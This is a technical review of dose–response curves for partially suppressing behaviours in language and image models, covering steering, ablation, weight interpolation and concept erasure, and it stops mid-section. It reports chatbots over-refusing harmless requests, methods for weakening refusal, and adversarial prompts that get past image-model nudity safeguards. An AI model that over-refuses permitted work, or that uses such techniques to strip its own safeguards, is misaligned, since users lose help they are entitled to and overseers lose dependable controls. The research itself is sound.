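# Threshold effects and dose–response curves in partial suppression of AI model behavior

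## What is partial suppression, and how is its dose measured?

Partial suppression means weakening a behavior or concept in a trained AI model without removing it altogether. For example, a chatbot may refuse too often. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes models that refuse to answer "how do I kill a Python process?" because the question looks violent. The developer of such a model would want to reduce refusals without eliminating them. Developers of image generators similarly want to reduce, but not eliminate, nudity or a particular painter's style.

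There are several ways to intervene, each with an adjustable strength that researchers often describe in the language of pharmacology. The dose is the strength of the intervention, and a dose–response curve plots how much of the behavior remains, or appears, at each dose. In some published curves, the behavior changes gradually. In others, it changes very little over much of the range, and most of the change occurs within a narrow band of doses, called a threshold. If the band is narrow enough, people may not be able to reliably reduce a behavior such as refusal by only a small amount.

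Suppression overlaps with unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it no longer shows particular knowledge or abilities. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of image models, distinguishes concept erasure, which stops a model from expressing a concept, from machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data. But many papers on image models call concept erasure "unlearning".

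### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Most of the interventions discussed here act on the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this running total and adds its own output to it. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an edit made halfway through the network can still affect the model's output.

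A list of numbers is also a vector, or arrow, in a space with many dimensions, and most steering research works on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses this "linear representation hypothesis" simply by treating the activation h as a sum of vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, one for each concept present. If one of those vectors represents refusal, shortening it should make the model less likely to refuse.

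Researchers usually find the direction by taking a difference of means. They run the model on prompts that show the behavior and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a steering vector.

It is less clear how far the assumption holds. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, collects a good deal of evidence for it but notes that not all representations are perfectly linear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the assumption a family of hypotheses. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) had found, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The dose therefore measures how much of one chosen direction an intervention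 has removed, not how much of the concept is gone.

### The three dials

The simplest dial is additive steering:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. If v points toward the behavior, a negative α suppresses it. The scale of α depends on the length of v and on the typical size of activations in the model, so raw coefficients from different models are not directly comparable. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the strongest effect in a Gemma model occurred at a coefficient of 2,000, while some conditions in a Qwen model were already degrading at 500.

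Partial ablation removes a chosen fraction of what is there:

h ← h − λ(h·u)u

The vector u has length one, and h·u is the activation's component along u. Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, and setting λ = 1 removes the component. *Centered Ablation* (2026) uses the same formula but also allows negative values of λ, which amplify the component.

Adding a multiple of u shifts every prompt's component along u by the same amount, while ablation removes a fraction λ of each component, so larger components shrink more. If one prompt produces a component of 5 and another a component of 1, adding −2u changes them to 3 and −1, which leaves the difference between them at 4. Ablating with λ = 0.4 changes them to 3 and 0.6, which reduces the difference to 2.4, and ablating with λ = 1 sets both to zero.

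The dose also depends on which layers are edited and how, so a paper needs to report both along with λ. Wang and colleagues ablate at every layer but add at only one, following earlier practice. Full ablation can be repeated without compounding, because removing a component that is already zero does nothing. Partial ablation does compound. If someone applies λ = 0.1 to the stream after each of 32 layers, whatever the first layer wrote along u shrinks by a tenth thirty-two times, leaving only about 3% of it. Developers can also build the edit into the weights, so that each layer writes a slightly smaller component. The same λ then shrinks each contribution just once and leaves 90% of it.

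Full ablation (λ = 1) also does not necessarily mean that the behavior is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that ordinary activations often lie far from zero, so setting a component to zero may produce activations that never occur in normal use. In one recurrent language model, fully ablating the refusal direction produced strings of stray digits and symbols. When they instead set the component to its average value on harmless prompts, the same model wrote coherent text.

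The remaining dial is weight interpolation, which works on the model's weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

Here t is the fraction of the way along a straight line from the original weights, θ₀, to the weights after unlearning, θᵤ, so at t = 0.5 every weight is halfway between its two values. Cheng and Amiri (2026) use this line in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* to study where forgetting sets in. Earlier, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) drew a line from an original model to one retrained without the unwanted data, and found that the loss (the training error) on the remaining data barely changed along it. This suggests that side effects may be small, but it doesn't show how quickly the unwanted knowledge fades. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that in image models it disappears abruptly. Suppression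 at t = 1 is only as thorough as the unlearning method that produced θᵤ.

### Reading a dose–response curve

A dose–response curve can show how much of a behavior remains at each dose. It starts near a ceiling, the level without suppression, and falls toward a floor, the level that remains however much the dose increases. The floor can be above zero. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), full ablation of a direction at all 80 layers of a model changed every completion, but the unwanted behavior remained in nine completions in one half of the experiment and five in the other.

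The midpoint of a dose–response curve is the dose that produces half of the maximum effect, which pharmacologists call the EC50. The slope at that point measures how abruptly the behavior declines as the dose increases.

The standard shape for such a curve is the logistic, a smooth S:

remaining behavior = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(s − m)))

The dose is s, the midpoint is m, and k is the steepness. When the behavior runs from 1 down to 0, the curve falls at a rate of k/4 at the midpoint. *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions* (2025) derives this property for the rising version of the curve in work on gene networks. Biologists more often use the Hill equation, whose exponent, the Hill coefficient, corresponds to k. In *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026), for instance, it measures how switch-like a bacterium's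 response to a chemical is. The Hill curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the dose, which suits drug concentrations because they are never negative. Steering coefficients can be zero or negative, so the plain logistic suits them better.

The logistic curve is easiest to understand through log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose the log-odds of a behavior are 4 − 2s at dose s. This corresponds to k = 2 and m = 2 in the formula above, with a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0.

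| Dose s | Log-odds | Probability of the behavior | Change from previous dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | −10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | −38 points |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | −38 points |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | −10 points |

Each extra unit of dose subtracts 2 from the log-odds, which divides the odds by about 7.4, but the effect on the probability varies. Someone who tried only s = 0 and s = 1 would conclude that the intervention is rather weak, yet going from s = 1 to s = 2 lowers the probability by almost four times as much as the first unit did.

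Now make the line steeper, with log-odds of 20 − 10s. The midpoint is still 2, but the behavior is practically certain at s = 1 and practically absent at s = 3. The fall from 90% to 10% took about 2.2 units of dose in the first example, and here it takes 0.44. Anyone testing whole-number doses would see a switch. The formula has not changed, only k, so on a logistic curve the difference between a gentle slope and a threshold is one of degree, and it depends partly on how finely someone samples the doses. (Why log-odds should move steadily with dose at all is a question for theory. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive an S-shaped curve for a simplified model.)

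The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the readout, the measure used to score the behavior. The same model can give a straight line in log-odds and an S-shaped curve in probability. *Playing Devil's Advocate* plots sycophancy both as a rate and as a logit. Other work reduces the curve to one number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes a "steerability" score from the average difference between two logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5. A single slope is a fair summary if the line is straight, but it can mislead when the readout is a probability. In the table, a line from the first dose to the last falls by 24 points per unit, about half the true slope at the midpoint.

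A smooth curve can also come from the readout. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) partially ablated a direction that carries information about distance in an image-recognition network, raising the dose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A probe's average error in estimating distance grew without a sharp threshold, from about 0.9 meters with no ablation to 1.6 meters with full ablation. But the probe was a linear function of the component being removed, so we would expect a gradual curve from the arithmetic alone. When a language model has to turn a changed activation into words, many more nonlinear steps separate the dose from the readout.

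The usable range is the set of doses strong enough to change the target behavior but too weak to wreck the rest of the output. It can be narrow. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the model stayed coherent up to a coefficient of 0.4 in either direction and produced gibberish beyond that. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) defines the limits more formally. The lower limit is the smallest coefficient with a statistically significant effect on the trait. The upper limit is the coefficient that gets the highest trait score before perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) rises by 50% or scores on standard benchmarks fall by 25%.

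Ignoring the usable range can produce a false midpoint. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted logistic curves to steered models in ordinary chat and again when they worked as tool-using agents. One agent's response rose to 0.995 at dose 30, then dropped to about zero at dose 43 because its output had become incoherent. This drop dominated the fit, which put the midpoint at 37 and implied that the agent needed a dose about 20 units higher than the same model did in chat. Judged by where the measured response first crossed one half, the agent instead needed a dose about 3.6 units lower. Pinto excluded the case.

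### Four meanings of graded control

Papers on steering often promise graded or fine-grained control. These terms can cover four different claims, and any evidence has to be judged against all four, because a steering method can satisfy one and fail another.

It may mean only that a larger dose always gives a larger effect. Hoppe and colleagues swept the coefficient for three personality traits, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and found that the score kept rising with the coefficient. They concluded that their vectors work as "precise, continuous control knobs". The rising score is encouraging, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion. The steep curve above, with log-odds of 20 − 10s, never reverses direction either, yet nearly all of its change happens within a narrow range of doses. They also left out every setting that raised perplexity by more than half, so their result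 applies only within the usable range. At stronger doses, the effect can reverse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of a trait typically rises and then falls as the coefficient grows.

A stronger claim is that intermediate levels can be reached. Wang and colleagues offer an example. Their coefficient sets how much of the true-refusal direction they subtract from the false-refusal vector before ablating that vector, so lower values weaken refusal more, the opposite of λ above. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, the model refused at 1, offered help with warnings at 0.8, and gave plain instructions at 0.6. The answer at 0.8 is intermediate, but an average of 50% across many prompts may not reflect intermediate answers. It could mean that the model half-complies with every prompt, that it refuses at random half the time, or that it refuses half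 of the prompts and fully answers the rest. A developer would probably care which of these is happening.

Another question is whether someone can predict what a given dose will do. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) built a test for this. It asked models for ten levels of qualities such as anger or formality, rated the intensity of the results, and measured how far the average at each level fell from an evenly spaced scale. Even spacing is convenient for users, but prediction does not require it. If the log-odds are known to be 4 − 2s, the dose that produces the behavior 25% of the time is about 2.55, and missing it by 0.1 either way gives something between 21% and 29%. A threshold still allows prediction in principle, but small errors in the dose matter much more. On the steep curve the right dose is about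 2.11, and the same error gives anything from 11% to 48%.

The hardest claim to establish is that a setting carries over to prompts it wasn't tuned on. Suppose a second prompt starts with log-odds of 8 instead of 4 and responds to the dose in the same way. At s = 2, the first prompt shows the behavior half the time and the second still shows it 98% of the time. Zhou and colleagues measure this variation separately, as the spread of intensities across questions at the same setting. Marshall and colleagues call a steering method "standardized" if a given parameter value produces the same degree of the behavior on every prompt. Plain additive steering failed their test on Llama 3 8B. At a coefficient of 0, the model gave career advice and refused to help build a botnet, and at 1 it refused both requests. Their own method, which first moves every activation to a common reference level along the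 refusal direction and then adds a chosen amount, came much closer. At 0 the model answered both requests, and at 1 it refused both. However, the curves for harmful and harmless prompts matched best slightly outside that range, at −0.5 and 1.5. Those settings switch refusal fully off or fully on, so the method was most consistent across prompts where it offered the least graded control.

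## What happens to a language model's output as steering gets stronger?

As the steering coefficient grows, the behavior it promotes usually strengthens and then weakens, and the writing gets worse. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The behaviors included formatting habits such as double spacing, personality traits, personas such as a pirate, misbehavior such as deception, and impersonations of people like Marie Curie. For each behavior, Bas and Novak computed a difference-of-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. They then used GPT-4.1 to score the answers for expression of the behavior, coherence and relevance to the question.

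The trait score typically rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell, forming an inverted U. Coherence and relevance dropped sharply as the coefficient increased and approached zero at large values. This probably explains why the trait score also fell, since a judge is unlikely to rate a string of repeated words as extraverted.

A minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting and style, kept gaining from stronger steering, plausibly because text can be double-spaced even when it is meaningless. Double spacing worked well, but writing in capital letters often fell short of what prompting achieved. Public figures did worst, and their quality fell early. The ranking of the other categories is less clear. Personality traits peak lower than personas in the description of the sweep, but in a later comparison with prompting they average 90.8 out of 100, while personas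 average 67.1.

The best coefficient also depends on how much data went into the vector. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and broke down later than vectors built from few. Bas and Novak also found that a larger gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict better steering (the correlation across the 50 behaviors was −0.045), so developers can't use that gap to choose a coefficient.

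### Where the text breaks down

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already reported this limit, after researchers steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at doses from −20 to 20. A feature here is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into many components, few of which are active at once. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. The researchers were surprised that this "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features. Steering within it still had large effects. For example, strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

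The usable range of doses was much narrower in a smaller open model. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made Claude fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. Louapre steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature for the Eiffel Tower and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 2 for mentions of the tower, fluency and instruction following. Low doses had little effect. The model began to mention the tower when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at the layer being steered, but fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly over the same range. At higher doses the model wrote "E E E E" and stopped mentioning the tower.

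Even the best coefficient was a poor compromise between mentioning the tower and staying fluent. On 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 0.78 for fluency, while an unsteered model told to mention the tower scored 1.55 for fluency. The best coefficient also changed with the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

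Half the typical activation size is therefore a reasonable place to start, but it comes from one feature in one model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes an experiment that scaled the steering strength to the size of the activations at each layer. Even with this scaling, the same set of coefficients wrecked the output at a late layer of one model and was too weak for most features at a late layer of a larger one.

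These experiments used exam questions or an odd obsession. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested steering on a more ordinary task, summarizing chats, news articles and scientific papers, in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how a judge model scored 250 summaries at each strength of a vector that controls how simple the language is. Negative strengths suppress simplicity.

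| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The usable range of steering here is fairly good. At a strength of −1, simplicity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.17, while fluency has lost only 0.04. The midpoint of the fall in simplicity is at about −0.5. Beyond −1, there is little simplicity left to remove, but fluency falls steeply, to 0.72 at −1.5 and 0.38 at −2. A developer who overshoots −1 by one unit therefore gets much worse text for almost no extra suppression.

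Braun and colleagues found that models start to invent facts that fit the steering before they start to repeat themselves, so watching for gibberish isn't enough. They checked 25 summaries at each of three strengths for contradictions of the source. When they steered sentiment in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the count rose from 4 without steering to 10 at −1.5 and 9 at 1.5. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 1 to 3 and 4 at the same strengths. One unsteered summary described criticism of Finnair over its flights through Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering, the model wrote that the airline "was praised" for reassuring passengers. The counts are small, but these errors are easy to miss because the sentences still read well.

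Most of these sweeps amplify a behavior, so they may overstate how much suppression damages output. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares the two directions for six personas in two models. Coherence collapsed at smaller doses, and more steeply, when the researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. The summaries show no such difference, with fluency of 0.72 at a steering strength of −1.5 and 0.69 at 1.5. This may be because suppressing a persona moves a model back toward its ordinary way of writing, whereas steering away from simple language moves it toward very complicated language, which is just as unusual.

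### Is it the direction or just the push?

Steering might also change a behavior because it disturbs the model in general, regardless of the concept the vector represents. Researchers can check for this by adding random vectors of the same length, as the sycophancy study *Playing Devil's Advocate* did with ten random vectors.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B 300 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model has to choose between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. They measured the log-odds of agreeing, calculated as the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer. Before steering, this was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen. They then added vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge", using coefficients of up to 5,000 in either direction for Gemma and 500 for Qwen.

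On average, these critical roles reduced sycophancy more and more up to a coefficient of 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen, although the full curves, including negative doses, did not move steadily in one direction. The random vectors make the two models look quite different:

| Model and dose | Change from the Skeptic vector | Average change from random vectors | Spread between random vectors (standard deviation) |
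|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2,000 | −0.71 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, 200 | −1.82 | −0.76 | 0.91 |

In Gemma, the direction clearly matters. Qwen's curve is steeper and the effect is larger, but random vectors also had substantial effects, some much larger than others. Part of Qwen's response may therefore have little to do with skepticism, and its steep curve is weak evidence of precise control if random vectors can produce much of it.

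The measured effect of steering also depends on the readout. The Judge vector lowered Qwen's log-odds by 1.70, nearly as much as the Skeptic vector did, but it lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for Skeptic. The rate changes only when the preferred answer flips, so a large shift in log-odds can leave most answers unchanged.

A breakdown can also look like success on a multiple-choice test. At a steering strength of 500, one steered version of Qwen got stuck repeating "the truth that is the truth". A model this degraded chooses between two answers roughly at random, so its sycophancy rate moves toward 50%. Since Qwen started at 84%, breaking it completely would look like a 34-point reduction, whereas the best working vector in the main comparison achieved 20.9. The researchers removed degraded conditions from their curves because the strongest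 steering could otherwise have looked the most effective.

### Can steering produce something in between?

Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, used graded doses of steering to get graded interpretations of sentences. If someone says that some pets like to sleep in the sun, listeners usually infer that not all do. The inference from "some" to "not all" is stronger than the one for other word pairs, such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", where "She is intelligent" doesn't strongly suggest that she isn't brilliant. Cho collected 121 such pairs and sorted them into five grades of inference strength, using earlier studies of how people interpret them.

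For each pair of words, Cho extracted activations from four models for a sentence with the weaker word ("some"), one with the stronger word ("all") and one that denies the stronger word ("not all"). Cho then moved the "some" activation in the direction from "all" to "not all" and checked whether it ended up closer to "all" or to "not all".

Giving every pair the same coefficient made the "not all" reading much more common but erased the differences between pairs. The rank correlation with the unsteered preferences was between −0.02 and 0.05. With five coefficients, the largest for the pairs that produce the strongest inference in people, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models encode graded sensitivity and that steering can recover it.

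The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Cho gave the stronger pairs larger doses, so they would probably have moved further even if the models had no graded sensitivity. Cho also never put the changed activations back into the models, so no model wrote or answered anything under steering. Each verdict was binary, so an intermediate score for a pair means that only some of its sentences crossed the threshold. The experiment does show that giving every item the same strong dose can erase differences between items, and that varying the dose can preserve some of them, but it didn't test whether a model can produce an intermediate answer.

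Two other experiments looked at models' behavior. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), language models play economic games, including one in which a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money. The researchers chose a target "switching point", the value at which the model's decision should flip. They tried a coarse set of doses, then repeatedly halved the most promising interval until the behavior was close enough to the target. Each decision is still binary, but the dose sets the value at which it flips. That is enough graded control for some purposes, but it requires measuring the model's behavior repeatedly for each target.

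*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) tests whether steering can give simulated survey respondents an emotion that researchers would normally induce with a prompt. Scores on a question measuring gratitude rose steadily with the steering dose. The lowest dose had less effect than the prompt and the highest had more, so a dose in between should roughly match the prompt. At the highest dose, however, the researchers could read only 72% of the answers, and the average score at that dose leaves out the other 28%.

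### Why the curves have different shapes

Adding a vector to a model's activations can produce a dose–response curve that rises, forms an inverted U or stays flat. The shape depends on how common the behavior was before steering, which doses the researchers tried and what they counted. For example, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), researchers steered one feature in a Gemma model and asked the model introspective questions, such as what it enjoys thinking about. In 36 answers at each dose, they counted how often it gave a disclaimer about being a language model and how often it spoke as "we".

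| Dose | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that use "we" |
|---|---|---|
| −400 (repetitive text) | 2.8% | 100% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 0% |
| 200 | 97.2% | 0% |
| 400 (repetitive text) | 55.6% | 0% |

Between 0 and −200, disclaimers decline fairly gradually, but the share of answers using "we" jumps from 5.6% to 86.1% in a single step. Whether the same answers show a threshold or a gradual slope therefore depends on which of the two is counted. Between 0 and 200, both measures are almost flat, because nearly every answer already has a disclaimer and almost none use "we". The fall in disclaimers at 400 may not be an effect of the feature, because the text has become repetitive by then.

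Steering can also change a model's probabilities without visibly changing its output. If the probability of a toxic sentence rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-odds rise by about 4.6, but a test with a few hundred outputs would almost certainly not detect the change. The S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, and tested on 11 models, has this kind of flat start. In the summarization experiments, steering Llama 8B toward toxicity had no visible effect below a strength of about 2, at which point the quality of the writing was also breaking down. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. But in Llama 3B, moderate steering produced much more toxic text when the prompt also asked for it, so the vector was probably having some effect before it became visible. Steering away from toxicity had no measurable effect because the summaries contained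 almost no toxic text to begin with.

Whether a curve keeps rising or eventually falls may depend on the largest dose it includes. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that models asked the intended type of question more reliably as the coefficient rose, but fluency fell at large coefficients. Its plots connect only the points where the fluency score stayed above 4.0 and show the rest as separate markers, so each line covers only the usable range. The scoring method can also change the curve's shape. In the summaries, the topic score fell at a strength of 5 because the text had degraded, but the sentiment score kept rising, presumably because a tool that counts positive words can still find many of them in broken sentences.

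The effect of stronger steering can differ between traits even when the method is the same. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered five traits in a Qwen model that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. At a multiplier of 2, the autonomy vector raised the number of independent tool calls per task from 0.30 to 2.10, and the effect was similar at 3. Above 5, the model stopped calling tools altogether. The vector for eagerness to use tools, at a multiplier of 2, raised the share of tasks in which the model used no tools from 38% without steering to 58%. At 3, the model made 4.26 calls per task, more than three times the number without steering, and most were web searches. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking made the model ask for help less often but didn't make it do more on its own.

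Yap describes these patterns as an inverted U, a phase transition and pure suppression, but these are strong labels for curves that mostly rest on three doses with 50 tasks each. With finer steps between doses, the apparent jump might turn out to be a steep slope. The differences between traits are harder to dismiss, because the tool-use and risk-taking vectors came from the same layer and from almost equally accurate probes, yet only the tool-use vector led the model to act more. Timing also mattered. When Yap applied the autonomy vector only while the model was writing, and not while it was reading the prompt, doses of 1 and 2 had no significant effect.

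## Do image models lose a concept gradually or all at once?

Lee and colleagues report in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that when an image model is gradually mixed with a version that has unlearned a concept, the concept often survives until the mixture reaches a certain point and then disappears. Other methods suppress a concept while the model generates an image. Their published results look more gradual, but they are averages that could hide many separate thresholds.

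Both kinds of evidence come from diffusion models, the usual type of image generator. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often about 50. At each step, a network predicts which part of the current picture is noise. The prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention. Two matrices in the network turn each token's embedding into a "key" and a "value", and each part of the unfinished picture takes in the values whose keys match it best. An unlearning method can change these matrices so that the words "Van Gogh" no longer produce their original keys and values.

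### Mixing a model with its unlearned version

Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for unlearning in image models. It provides a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, trained further on 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, along with classifiers that recognize them. Before unlearning, the classifiers name the right style or object in the model's images more than 98% of the time, so a style that is missing after unlearning is unlikely to be one the original model couldn't draw.

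Every prompt follows the pattern of "A cat image in Van Gogh style". To check whether a style is gone, the researchers generate 40 images in that style, five for each of eight objects, and count how many the classifier still assigns to it. To check whether an object is gone, they generate five images of it in each of 12 styles. They also measure retention, which is how often the model still draws other concepts correctly.

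The researchers then interpolated between the weights of the original model and the unlearned one, and generated images from the mixtures. For many concepts, the images looked the same as the original model's over a wide range of mixtures, until the target abruptly disappeared past a threshold that differed between concepts. The classifier's accuracy stayed near 100% at most mixtures and then dropped sharply to 0%. If the mixtures were evenly spaced, a typical threshold was therefore past the halfway point. Retention also changed sharply at these thresholds, which suggests that at least some of the side effects occur with the erasure. Cheng and Amiri found this kind of threshold in language models too.

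Lee and colleagues call erasure "all-or-nothing", although they report the pattern for many concepts, not all. The images themselves looked unchanged before the threshold, which matters because a classifier's labels can make a change look sharper than it is. The collapse in accuracy also shows that a concept's images flip at about the same threshold. Accuracy is an average over many images, so it would decline slowly if their thresholds differed widely.

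The edit itself enters the network gradually. In a simplified account, Lee and colleagues treat a concept as a single token and unlearning as a change to the two cross-attention matrices. The key is the product of one matrix and the token's embedding, so interpolating the weights gives

k(t) = (1 − t)k₀ + tkᵤ

Here k₀ is the original key and kᵤ is the key after unlearning. The same holds for the value. At t = 0.4, the key has moved exactly 40% of the way to kᵤ, yet the image may look the same as before. On this account, the abruptness must arise afterward, in the matching of keys, in later layers or over the many rounds of denoising.

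It may also matter that some unlearning methods replace a concept instead of gradually removing it. Concept Ablation, one of the methods Lee and colleagues tested, trains the model to treat the target as a harmless stand-in, called an anchor. When the researchers used the same anchor for different targets, the weights changed in highly correlated ways, so the change depends mostly on the anchor. A mixture of the two models might then produce either the target or the anchor, with nothing in between. This is a guess, because Lee and colleagues don't use the anchor finding to explain the threshold.

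Weight interpolation is therefore a poor way to tone down a painter's style when the style disappears all at once, because most settings have no visible effect and the rest remove the style entirely.

### Merging several erasures

The threshold also causes trouble for developers who receive several removal requests over time. If they unlearn one concept after another, starting each time from the latest model, the damage builds up. After 12 removals, the model that Lee and colleagues tested could no longer generate meaningful images. They attribute this to drift, the movement of the weights far from their original values. Unlearning all the concepts together from the original model causes much less drift, but the developer has to repeat all the earlier work at each request.

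An option that takes less compute is to unlearn each concept separately, starting from the original model, and then merge the resulting models. The researchers used TIES-Merging, which keeps only the largest weight changes from each model and averages them. Of the general remedies they tried, this preserved other concepts best overall.

However, averaging dilutes each erasure. In an unweighted average of two models, each contributes half of its change, which corresponds to t = 0.5. In an average of 12, each contributes about 8%. If the thresholds lie past the halfway point, the merged model could still draw everything it was supposed to forget. It would also score very well on retaining other concepts, because a merge too weak to erase the targets has little effect on anything else.

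Unequal weights can't always remove every concept. Suppose one concept disappears at t = 0.4 and another at t = 0.7, and the two erasures don't affect each other. An equal average removes the first and leaves the second untouched. No weighted average of the two models can remove both, because the weights must sum to 1 and the two thresholds sum to 1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers must choose the weights carefully to keep every concept above its threshold.

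A developer could instead add the changes without averaging them, so that each erasure keeps its full dose, but this moves the weights further from the original. If 12 changes are equally large and unrelated to each other, their sum is about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as large as one of them.

The dilution is less severe when the changes overlap, as they do when concepts share an anchor. If 12 equally large changes had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average would still contain about 82% of each one, compared with 8% if they were uncorrelated. Using one anchor for many concepts might therefore make merging easier, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

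### Suppressing a concept during generation

Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene at each denoising step. The simplest is negative prompting. The model makes one noise prediction for the user's prompt, one for the unwanted concept and one for no prompt at all. The difference between the last two points toward the unwanted concept, so the method subtracts a multiple of it:

ε ← ε(prompt) − w[ε(unwanted) − ε(no prompt)]

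This is additive steering applied to noise predictions, with w as the dose. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared negative prompting with other ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used four sets of adversarial prompts, which attackers have optimized to get past safeguards, and counted an attack as successful if a nudity detector scored the image above 0.6. They tested one method, SLD, at three of its preset strengths, so its results form a short dose–response curve. The table's last column shows how well images match ordinary, harmless prompts.

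| Method | Ring-A-Bell 77 | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | Match to harmless prompts (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 89.5% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 |
| SLD, medium | 92.6% | 90.7% | 68.3% | 94.5% | 30.83 |
| SLD, strong | 85.3% | 91.4% | 58.5% | 91.3% | 30.11 |
| SLD, max | 68.5% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 |
| Negative prompting | 16.8% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 |
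| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 |

None of the SLD columns shows a collapse like the one in weight interpolation. The medium setting hardly reduces successful attacks, although it already makes harmless images match their prompts slightly less well. The stronger settings reduce successful attacks moderately. But even the strongest leaves at least half of the attacks working, so all three might lie on the early, flat part of a curve that gets steeper later.

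Negative prompting pushes every image with the same weight, whether or not the unwanted concept is there. Concept Removal Guidance, the method that Choi and colleagues propose, first estimates how strongly the concept is present. At each step, it compares two distances between noise predictions:

‖ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)‖² − ‖ε(prompt) − ε(unwanted)‖²

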